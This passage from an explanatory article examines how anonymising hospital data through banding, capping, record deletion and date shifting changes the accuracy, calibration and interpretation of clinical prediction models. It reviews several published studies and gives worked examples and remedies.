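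They used ARX to reach a k of 3, together with l-diversity and in some versions t-closeness. The program could put ages into bands of 5, 10 or 30 years or replace them with group averages. It could also shorten diagnosis codes and replace the name of the sending hospital with its district or city. When this wasn't enough, it deleted patients' records or blanked out a whole field. The table shows four of the results.

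| Version | Patients left | Predictors left | AUROC compared with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least altered | 1,113 | 13 | no significant difference |
| No patients deleted | 1,155 | 9 | no significant difference |
| Fewest patients | 396 | 11 | no significant difference |
| Fewest predictors | 1,119 | 7 | significantly different |

The AUROCs ranged from 0.695 to 0.787. Only the two versions with seven predictors differed significantly from the original. In both, ARX had blanked out age and diagnosis, which removed age itself and five predictors that depended on the diagnosis. These versions kept 97 per cent of the patients, so the loss came almost entirely from the missing fields.

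The other versions may also have lost accuracy. If half of the remaining 396 patients stayed longer than six hours, an AUROC of 0.75 would be uncertain by about 0.05 either way, so a moderate loss could easily have gone undetected. According to their description of the method, Im and colleagues also evaluated each model on its own version of the data. This excluded the patients whom ARX had deleted, whose unusual combinations of age, diagnosis and hospital may have made them the hardest to predict. Several of the privacy settings also produced identical data, so the 19 versions contain at most 15 different datasets.

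The study reveals little about age bands because every model, including the original, used age only as an indicator of whether the patient was at least 60. A band of 30–59 gives the same result for this indicator as an exact age within it. Coarser ages could affect the model only if a band or a group average put patients on the wrong side of 60.

Models trained on the least altered version of the data kept their accuracy partly because that version offered patients little protection. Im and colleagues treated only sex and age as quasi-identifiers in that version and left the diagnosis and sending hospital exact. In the original data, diagnosis and sending hospital alone singled out 94 per cent of patients.

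The estimated effects of individual predictors changed more than the AUROC did. In a version of the data with 547 patients, cancer and respiratory disease were no longer statistically significant predictors of a long stay. Cutting the number of patients from 1,155 to 547 widens confidence intervals by about 45 per cent, so the two predictors could have lost significance even if all the remaining values were exact.

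### What disappears when patients are deleted

Deleting records can also change results for unaltered fields. *The Costs of Anonymization* describes 200 altered versions of a German dataset on 5,217 people with chronic kidney disease. The researchers treated age, sex, height, weight, body mass index and a history of kidney biopsy as quasi-identifiers, and tried two approaches. The generic approach was meant for users whose plans were unknown, and its stricter settings produced 20-year age bands. The other was tailored to one study and limited age bands to ten years. Both could delete up to 10 per cent of records.

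The researchers repeated the descriptive statistics from an earlier paper rather than training a prediction model, and measured how far the confidence intervals from the original and altered data overlapped. The average overlap was above 90 per cent at every privacy level. But this average left out age, height, weight and BMI, because ranges can't be compared with exact numbers in this way, and it included two analyses that used no altered fields. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of 20-year age bands.

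The study does provide some evidence about the effect of deleting records. At the strictest setting of the tailored approach, the number of women without diabetes fell from 1,462 to 1,218. Although the researchers left all laboratory values exact, the intervals from the original and altered data for the share of these women with high levels of protein in their urine overlapped by only 20 per cent. The intervals for the share who had had a kidney biopsy, 22.2–27.1 and 29.7–34.5 per cent, didn't overlap.

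*The Costs of Anonymization* also cites an earlier study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models' overall accuracy held up on altered data, although some individual performance measures changed significantly.

Deletion affects rare events most. In *A proposed de-identification framework for a cohort of children*, Mawji, Longstaff and colleagues (2022) prepared data on 1,750 acutely ill children who had come to a hospital in Jinja, Uganda. To reach a k of 15, they removed 45 of the 53 quasi-identifiers, including death, because only ten children had died. As a result, nobody can use the released file to train a model of mortality.

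The software blanked out only 9 per cent of the entries in the field for urgent referrals, but these included most of the "yes" answers, so the number of children with a recorded urgent referral fell from 99 to 9. A user who looked only at the percentage of missing values would not notice how little information was left in the field.

### The effect of age in Ugandan children

Mawji and colleagues protected the fields they considered most important for prediction and deleted only 1 per cent of ages, so their results for age are closer to a test of banding. They replaced ages in months with whole years and merged all children aged five or over into one group. In the original data, older children were significantly less likely to be admitted to hospital. After banding, they reported a significant difference from babies under one only for children aged three and over.

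Much of this change may come from how the second model used the age bands. The original model treated age as a number and estimated a single slope from all the children. The second compared each age group separately with the babies. Only 68 children in the altered data were four years old, and the same effect is harder to detect in smaller groups.

The variance formula supports this explanation. The children's ages had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, so one-year bands remove only about 1.5 per cent of the variance. Merging the children over five removes more. If Mawji and colleagues had given each band its average age and fitted a single slope, they might have recovered much of the effect.

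The published numbers are also inconsistent. The results for four-year-olds and for children of five or over are marked as significant in the table, but both confidence intervals include the value for no effect. The odds ratio for boys changes from 0.84 to 1.20, which would reverse the effect of sex, but according to the text boys were less likely to be admitted in both versions. The researchers analysed one predictor at a time and didn't report the accuracy of any model, so the study is weak evidence about how much banding harms model performance.

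The concern about babies is more convincing. About 45 per cent of the children were under one, and the first age band gave them all the same age. This could matter a great deal to a model used to decide how urgently a child needs care.

### Four methods applied to the same patients

In *Comparison of anonymization techniques regarding statistical reproducibility*, Pau, Bachot and colleagues (2025) tested four methods on the records of 315 French patients with early breast cancer. Most of the researchers worked for the drug company Roche. Two of the methods generated artificial patients, and the other two altered the fields one by one. A specialist company carried out one of these, mainly by grouping values. The other was a self-service tool that used several techniques, including random noise.

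The researchers repeated 76 analyses on each altered dataset and counted how many gave results similar to those from the original data. The last column covers only the survival and logistic regression models and the final survival curves.

| Method | All analyses | Survival and regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouping | 79% | 75% |
| Self-service tool | 78% | 100% |
| Artificial patients based on similar real ones | 63% | 70% |
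| Artificial patients from a general model | 22% | 25% |

The self-service tool's users had left 37 per cent of the fields unchanged, including all those that the survival and regression models needed, so its perfect score does not show that altered data work well.

The specialist company had deleted the date of birth, so the researchers couldn't calculate age, and every analysis that used age failed. The company could have avoided these failures by calculating each patient's age before deleting the date of birth, then releasing the age in bands.

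The self-service tool added noise that made the BMI values unusable. The average BMI rose from 26 to about 50 million, and at least a quarter of the patients with a recorded BMI had a value of 1 or less. A simple check for impossible values would have caught these errors before release. Under the grouping method, the average BMI stayed at 26.

For the survival and regression models, Pau and colleagues mainly checked whether a predictor was still significant at the 15 per cent level, so an effect could shrink by half and still count as reproduced. They didn't measure how accurately any of the models predicted outcomes.

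### Better scores from a distorted outcome

A model can appear to improve when a hospital alters the outcome the model predicts. *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss*, published in September 2026, describes a test on 719,387 stays at University Hospital Mannheim in Germany. The researchers used a program called ARX to alter the main diagnosis and the length of stay, but did not include age. ARX replaced each length of stay with an average for a group of stays, then masked both the diagnosis and the length of stay if their combination was still too rare.

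The researchers then fitted a model to estimate length of stay from the diagnosis, the patient and the year of admission. Its typical error fell from 8.57 days on the original data to 1.58 days when k was 5. The averaging had reduced the standard deviation of the stays from 9.7 days to about 3.3, so the error fell because there was much less variation to predict, not because the model had learned anything new about patients.

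Suppose three patients stay for 10, 14 and 30 days, and the hospital releases all three stays as 16 days. A model that predicts 16 days for each patient makes no error on the released data, but its prediction for the third patient is 14 days too short. The hospital has to compare the model's predictions with the true lengths of stay to find out how well the model works.

The share of variation that the model attributed to the diagnosis rose from 29 to 83 per cent for the same reason. The order of diagnoses from shortest to longest stay hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97 at a k of 5. But for about 7 per cent of diagnoses, nearly all with effects close to zero in the original data, the effect on the estimated stay reversed direction. Prostate cancer, for instance, went from almost no effect to a clearly shorter stay.

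Averaging and masking caused different kinds of damage in Mannheim. ARX masked only 0.8 per cent of stays at a k of 5 and 2.6 per cent at a k of 15, so averaging must account for most of the lost variation, which was almost the same at every k. Masking mainly removed rare diagnoses, reducing the number of different diagnosis codes from 7,715 to 4,814 at a k of 5 and to 3,256 at a k of 15.

The researchers had prevented ARX from shortening the codes to see the effect of masking alone. A hospital that shortened codes first would probably need to mask fewer of them. The hospital also shouldn't rely on ARX's own estimate of the damage. ARX reported an information loss of only 7 to 9 per cent and gave no warning that the variation in lengths of stay had collapsed.

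### Measuring each loss separately

A hospital that holds the exact data can train the same kind of model four times to find out which change does the most harm. The AUROCs in this example are invented.

| Training data | AUROC | Loss at this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All patients and fields, exact values | 0.850 | – |
| Distinctive patients deleted | 0.843 | 0.007 |
| Some fields deleted as well | 0.821 | 0.022 |
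| Remaining values made coarser as well | 0.816 | 0.005 |

Here, narrower age bands and finer laboratory ranges could recover about 0.005, compared with about 0.022 from restoring the deleted fields. The hospital would do better to release another field in coarse ranges than to narrow its existing ranges.

The hospital needs to test all four models on the same patients, including some it would delete from the release. Otherwise the test leaves out the people for whom the models may work worst. The hospital can also delete the same number of patients at random and train the model again. If accuracy falls by less than 0.007, part of the original loss came from which patients were missing rather than how many.

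The order of the steps affects the results, because one field can partly replace another. Making creatinine coarser may do little harm while the model has an exact age, but more harm once age is removed. The hospital should therefore try more than one order. It should also repeat the experiment with different random splits of the patients, since a difference of 0.005 can easily arise by chance.

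## Training and interpreting a model on altered data

A researcher usually can't recover the exact values from an altered dataset, but can avoid adding further errors. Some of the largest errors come from misreading what a released value represents, or from giving the trained model more exact inputs than it was trained on.

### Finding out what the hospital changed

For each field, the researcher needs to know the method, the cut points, the value that represents each range and how extreme values were handled. In INSPIRE, according to Lim and colleagues, an age of 50 stands for 47.5 to 52.4 years, or 48 to 52 in whole years. A user who takes it to mean 50 to 54 will overestimate these patients' ages by two years on average. The team also excluded patients under 18 or over 90, so the lowest age, 20, covers 18 to 22, and the highest, 90, covers only 88 to 90.

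Deleted information is easier to overlook than altered values. Lim and colleagues removed rare diseases by the first three characters of the diagnosis code, which also removed some common conditions, including epilepsy, sleep disorders and cirrhosis. A researcher who assumes that patients without a code don't have the disease will conclude that no patient in the 131,109 operations had epilepsy.

Anyone who publishes results from altered data should tell readers about the alterations. Many articles don't, but *Higher intraoperative arterial-to-end-tidal carbon dioxide gradients are associated with postoperative respiratory morbidity* explains in two sentences that INSPIRE's numbers are discretised and differ from the original bedside measurements.

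### Checking the data for traces

Documentation can be incomplete, so the researcher should also count the distinct values in each field. A creatinine field with hundreds of thousands of results and only 21 different values has clearly been rounded. If 2.5 per cent of results share the highest value, the hospital has probably capped the values.

Traces of the rounding remain even in published summaries. In *Perioperative neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio trajectories*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied heart surgery patients from INSPIRE. They don't mention the rounding, but in their first table all twelve medians and quartiles for age are multiples of five, and the twelve figures for creatinine include only seven different values.

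Random shifts leave other signs, such as too many patients at the youngest permitted age, or a three-year-old who weighs 30 kg.

The same checks reveal fields that still contain errors. Lim and colleagues report a standard deviation of 69.8 cm for height, whereas about 9 cm is typical for adults. A single entry of about 25,000 cm would explain the difference.

Standard cleaning routines can distort data in fields that the hospital has already capped. In *Integration of intraoperative data in interpretable machine learning models*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models on 57,055 INSPIRE operations to predict kidney injury. Before training, they replaced the highest 1 per cent of values with random values between the 95th and 99.5th percentiles. In a capped field, the top 2.5 per cent of values are identical, so this routine either changes nothing or gives some of the sickest patients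 invented results.

### Category, single number or interval

A researcher can give a model each range as a category, as a single number or as an interval with two ends.

If the ranges are treated as categories, the model estimates a separate risk for each one without assuming how risk changes from one range to the next. This works well for three or four broad ranges. But with 21 levels for each of a dozen blood tests, a logistic regression has to estimate 240 coefficients, and INSPIRE has fewer than seven hospital deaths per coefficient. Treating the ranges as categories also discards their order, so the model can't use the fact that 1.35 lies between 1.17 and 2.10.

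Representing each range by a single number, such as its average, keeps the ranges in order and requires only one slope per test. *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that because these numbers are on the original scale, the finished model can run on new data without recoding. This is also a risk, because the software will process an exact value without warning that the training data contained only rounded ones.

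An interval also gives the model information about how precise a value is. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who promises to arrive in twenty minutes. A listener understands that this is less precise than "nineteen minutes", but an algorithm treats both as equally precise unless it has more information. The paper is about recorded times, but the same applies to blood results.

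If the same cut points apply to everybody, the two ends of a range add no information, because the level already determines them. They help when a researcher combines datasets. In the invented creatinine example from earlier, a released 2.10 stands for any value from 1.60 to 3.90, while a 2.10 from a hospital with exact data is the actual value.

For most projects, a single number is a reasonable start, together with a yes-or-no field that marks capped values.

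### Kidney injuries that vanish or appear

Rounding does more damage when researchers calculate the outcome from altered values, because the model then trains on wrong labels. A common example is acute kidney injury, which is defined as a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or at least 1.5-fold within a week.

The table applies the invented levels to four patients tested on two consecutive days. The last column gives the smallest and largest change the released ranges allow.

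| Measured | Real change | Released | Apparent change | Possible change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.70, 3.60 | +1.90 | 2.10, 2.10 | 0 | −2.30 to +2.30 |
| 1.59, 1.61 | +0.02 | 1.35, 2.10 | +0.75 | +0.01 to +2.66 |
| 0.84, 1.12 | +0.28 | 0.83, 1.17 | +0.34 | +0.28 to +0.41 |
| 0.80, 1.30 | +0.50 | 0.80, 1.35 | +0.55 | +0.43 to +0.80 |

The first patient's creatinine more than doubles, but the released values don't change. The second patient is stable but appears to meet both parts of the definition of injury. The third falls just short of the limit but appears to exceed it. Only the fourth patient certainly has an injury, because even the smallest possible rise is above 0.3.

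A researcher who knows the cut points can sort every patient into one of three groups. The injury is certain if the smallest possible rise is at least 0.3, and the patient doesn't meet this part of the definition if the largest possible rise is below 0.3. The remaining patients are uncertain, so the researcher can run the analysis once counting them as injured and once not. If the two runs lead to different conclusions, the data are too coarse to answer the question.

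Hu and colleagues used similar limits to identify kidney disease between 8 and 90 days after surgery. They found it in 298 of 1,975 patients, and 85 of those diagnoses were based on a single creatinine result. The patients with kidney disease had a median of 17 creatinine tests in that period. When a stable patient's creatinine is near the edge of a wide range, each test is another chance for the patient to appear ill. The number of the 85 cases that arose this way depends on INSPIRE's actual levels, which the article doesn't give.

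Caps can also keep every released value below a fixed cutoff. Hu and colleagues excluded patients whose creatinine was 4.0 or more before surgery, and Do and colleagues excluded those above 4.5. In the invented hospital, the highest released value is 3.90, so neither rule would exclude anyone.

Do and colleagues predicted only more serious kidney injuries, in which creatinine at least doubles or the patient needs dialysis. This outcome is less sensitive to small errors in creatinine but more sensitive to the cap. If a patient's recorded creatinine starts at the level of 2.10, it can rise only to 3.90, or 1.86 times as high, so the data can't show a serious injury unless the patient needs dialysis. If INSPIRE's levels are similar, a model could learn that poor kidney function before surgery protects against kidney injury afterwards.

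The best remedy is to ask the hospital to calculate the outcome from exact values and release it as a yes-or-no field. This reveals something about the hidden results, but less than releasing the size of the rise would.

### Trained on altered values, used on exact ones

A model trained on altered data will usually receive exact values when doctors use it. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (2019), Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues simulated what happens when the measurements a model uses are more or less exact than those in its training data. They trained logistic regressions on 2,000 simulated patients, tested them on 2,000 others and repeated the test 10,000 times for each scenario. The table covers models with one input and purely random error. It shows medians for the slopes and averages for the other results.

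| Measurements in use | AUROC in training data | AUROC in use | Calibration slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less exact than in training | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| Equally exact | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| More exact than in training | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

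The last row describes a model trained on shifted ages and used on real ones. It ranks patients better than it did in training, and its average predicted risk is correct. But it still has the flattened slope it learned from the noisy data, so it underestimates high risks and overestimates low ones. A developer who checks only the AUROC would miss this error.

Luijken and colleagues simulated much larger errors than most hospitals would introduce. Their noise had a standard deviation between half and twice the spread of the true values, while shifting adult ages by up to 3 years adds noise of about a tenth of their spread. The problem is realistic for children, because a shift of up to 5 years leaves about 66 per cent of the effect of age in the model. If the odds of a complication quadruple between two ages, a model trained on the shifted ages estimates only about a 2.5-fold increase, even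 when a doctor enters the child's exact age.

A model trained on the average of each range learns roughly the right slope in the middle of the scale, but its predictions can be unreliable at the capped ends. Suppose a logistic regression estimates that the odds of death double with each extra 1 mg/dL of creatinine. In the training data, the dialysis patient's 8.60 appears as 3.90, which gives about 9 times the odds of a patient at 0.80. If a hospital enters the exact 8.60, the model predicts more than 220 times the odds.

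Decision trees don't extrapolate like this, but they can put patients in the wrong group. Software often places a split halfway between neighbouring training values, for example at 3.00 when the levels are 2.10 and 3.90. In the training data, a patient with a creatinine of 3.50 was recorded as 2.10 and fell below the split. If the model is later given the exact value of 3.50, the patient falls above the split and is assigned the risk of those with the highest 2.5 per cent of results.

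To make new patients' data match the altered training data, hospitals can apply the same cut points and caps to each value before the model uses it. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how hospitals repeat the extraction and preparation steps at the bedside, typically by reusing the code. For a model trained on INSPIRE, those steps include rounding a 54-year-old's age to 55 and taking the median of vital signs over five minutes, so the model can't use the vital signs until the five minutes are over.

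If a programmer rounded ages down to a multiple of five, turning 54 into 50, patients would appear two years younger on average than similar patients in the training data. When Luijken and colleagues added a constant to every measurement, the average predicted risk became wrong but the AUROC hardly changed. A developer who checked only the AUROC would therefore miss this mistake.

If a model was trained on randomly shifted ages, adding a random number to a real patient's age would give the same patient a different predicted risk each time. A hospital can instead enter the exact age and correct the model's predictions with local data.

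### Trained on exact values, tested on ranges

Lim and colleagues also offer INSPIRE for testing existing models, most of which other researchers will have trained on exact values. Such a model may score badly on it because the sickest patients' results are capped, even if the model would work well in the Seoul hospital.

A model's developers can check how much rounding lowers its performance by rounding their own test data in the same way as INSPIRE's. If rounding lowers the AUROC on their own patients from 0.88 to 0.87, but the AUROC on INSPIRE is 0.80, most of the gap has another cause, such as different patients or different care.

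*Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) proposes a more formal analysis that estimates how an expected difference in measurement will affect a model before anyone uses it. Its example is a model of diabetes risk, with body mass index measured in different ways. A hospital that altered its own data can do this analysis more reliably than most, because it knows exactly how the altered and original values differ.

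### Reading thresholds and importance

A model trained on ranges has no information about how risk changes within a range. A tree model trained on them has a stepped risk curve, and the position of each step depends partly on the hospital's cut points.

Do and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raises or lowers a prediction, and plotted the results against what they call the true value of each measurement. They reported a higher risk of kidney injury when haemoglobin was below about 11.9 g/dL or the breathing rate was above about 18.3 breaths a minute. They don't mention in the main text that INSPIRE rounds these values. If the dataset has no breathing rates between 18 and 20, it can't distinguish a threshold of 18.3 from one of 19.5.

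They located the thresholds by drawing straight trend lines through the points, which would also hide any steps or plateaus. The finding that anaemia goes with higher risk may well be sound, but a doctor shouldn't use 11.9 as a cutoff for treatment. Their threshold for operation length, about 220 minutes, is less affected because INSPIRE doesn't replace durations with percentile levels.

A tree model's risk curve is flat at the capped ends of a variable's range. The model assigns the same risk to a creatinine of 4 and a creatinine of 12, and a reader could mistake this flat section for a biological plateau. The researcher should end the plot at the highest released value and state how many patients have that value.

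Importance scores are also hard to compare between altered and unaltered fields. As the earlier calculation with children's heights showed, a model can attribute much of a blurred variable's effect to an exact variable that correlates with it. In INSPIRE, the unaltered ASA class may therefore rank higher than it would if the blood results were exact. To see how much a model relies on kidney function, a researcher can remove creatinine, urea and the other related inputs together and measure how far accuracy falls.

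### Children, the very old and patients with extreme results

The same alteration costs some patients much more than others. Luijken and colleagues give a formula for the AUROC of a single measurement that follows a bell curve among both the patients with the outcome and those without:

AUROC = Φ(difference between the two averages ÷ √(sum of the two variances))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose adults who have a complication are on average 12 years older than those who don't, and ages in both groups have a standard deviation of 16. Among children, the difference is 3 years and the standard deviation is 4. In both cases, exact age gives an AUROC of 0.70. A shift of up to 10 years adds 33.3 to each variance, which lowers the AUROC to 0.69 for adults and 0.62 for children.

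For the very old, altered data may contain no usable detail. INSPIRE includes no patients over 90, and MIMIC-IV gives everyone over 89 the same age, 91. A model trained on either dataset is extrapolating if it uses age to assign a 97-year-old a different risk from a 91-year-old.

Capping results at 2.5 per cent affects more than 2.5 per cent of patients. Each test is capped at both ends, so 5 per cent of its results lose their true value. If the dozen blood tests in Lim and colleagues' mortality model were unrelated, 46 per cent of patients would have at least one capped result. The real share is probably lower because extreme results tend to occur together in very sick patients, who therefore lose detail on several tests at once.

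### The sepsis study

A hospital might prefer to delete the patients who stand out most and leave everyone else's data exact. Wei, Benson and Capan (2025), in *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing*, tested how this affects models that identify sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

One study used records of 119,871 adults from two US hospitals. Under one of its definitions, a patient was vulnerable if fewer than ten people in the data shared the same age, sex, race, ethnicity, length of stay and number of visits. This applied to 41,445 patients, or 35 per cent, including nearly half of those over 70, almost all Hispanic patients and almost all patients with more than two visits.

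Vulnerable patients were also more likely to have sepsis. After the researchers matched each patient with sepsis to five without it, 20.9 per cent of vulnerable patients had sepsis, compared with 16.7 per cent of patients overall.

The researchers then trained six kinds of model. The table shows two of them, and for the altered data it shows the researchers' own method. Recall is the share of sepsis cases that a model detects, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

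| Data | Logistic regression: recall, precision | Random forest: recall, precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 62%, 71% | 60%, 71% |
| Vulnerable patients deleted | 43%, 63% | 35%, 65% |
| Everyone kept, six fields altered | 62%, 71% | 60%, 71% |

Deletion lowered precision for all six models and recall for all except naive Bayes. Recall for naive Bayes rose from 44 to 62 per cent, while its precision fell from 60 to 40 per cent. Wei and colleagues overlook this when they write that recall fell for every model.

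The model trained on altered data performed well partly because of the study's design. The researchers matched patients with and without sepsis on age, sex, race and ethnicity, so these four fields could contribute little to the predictions even when exact, and altering them could do little harm. The study also left laboratory values unaltered, so it did not test the effect of releasing them as ranges.

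The study tested each model on patients from the same version of the data it was trained on, so the low recall after deletion applies only to the patients who remained. It did not test a model trained without vulnerable patients on those patients, and recall for them could be even lower. The study gives good reason not to delete a third of the patients, but it is weak evidence that altering ages is harmless.

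### Test scores when the year is hidden

Date shifting hides the year of treatment, so researchers usually split the patients into training and test sets at random. The model can then learn from patients treated after those it is tested on, which is impossible in real use.

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking clinical prediction*, obtained the real years for 21,877 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III through a limited data use agreement. They trained models to predict death using measurements from the first day. The models' AUROC fell by 0.3 on data from ten years later.

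The hospital replaced its record system in 2008, and the new system used different codes. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. For a model trained on the old codes, those fields were empty in the new system's records.

In a longer study, *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) compared a random split with a realistic test, in which the model trained on all earlier years and predicted the next. They ran both tests on the 181 original fields, and again after clinical experts had combined the fields into 68 groups, so that the old and new codes for heart rate became one input. The table gives the AUROC for a random forest.

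| Inputs | Random split | Later years | Overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 181 original fields | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.054 |
| 68 clinical groups | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.017 |

The random split overstated the performance of both versions, but grouping removed most of the difference. The change of codes therefore caused much of the problem, and the effect might be smaller at a hospital that kept one record system.

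The three-year periods in MIMIC-IV now let researchers train on earlier patients and test on later ones. INSPIRE's users can't do this, because its relative times don't show whether a patient's first admission was in 2011 or 2020. They can ask the Seoul hospital to run the test internally, or to release a field that divides patients into an earlier and a later group. This field would make patients somewhat easier to re-identify, but much less so than the exact year would.

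### Testing the model inside a hospital

Before doctors rely on the model, the hospital should run it on recent, unaltered records without showing the doctors its predictions. This tests the rounding code, the units and the effect of time together. Calibrating the model on the altered data doesn't replace this test. Do and colleagues calibrated their models within INSPIRE and had no outside data to test them on, so their results don't show whether the predicted risks would be right for patients with exact measurements.

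The hospital can correct a poor calibration by fitting a second, very small model to its own patients:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds predicted by the original model

Here b is the calibration slope from Luijken and colleagues' simulations. If b is 1.5, the original predictions were too close to the average, and the formula spreads them out. The value of a corrects risks that are too high or too low overall. The formula can't restore differences between patients that the model never learned.

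The hospital should check the model's performance separately for children, the oldest patients and patients with capped results, because good performance on everyone else can hide errors in these groups. The hospital may need a long test period. If 1.2 per cent of patients die, as in INSPIRE, 10,000 operations include only about 120 deaths, and few of those will be in any one of these groups.

### Common symptoms and remedies

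| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good AUROC, but risks too close to the average | Trained on shifted values, used on exact ones | Recalibrate on local exact data |
| Absurd risks for patients with extreme results | Trained on capped values | Apply the same caps before predicting |
| Established model scores badly on a new dataset | Trained on exact values, tested on ranges | Round the original test data the same way and compare |
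| Kidney injuries appear and vanish within a day | Small changes cross the edge of a wide range | Separate certain from uncertain cases, or ask the hospital for the outcome |
| Risk stops rising at the highest value | Capped extremes | End the plot there and count the patients at the cap |
| A rounded test seems surprisingly unimportant | A correlated exact field has taken over its effect | Remove related inputs together |
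| Accuracy drops soon after introduction | Random split mixed earlier and later years | Test on later patients before use |
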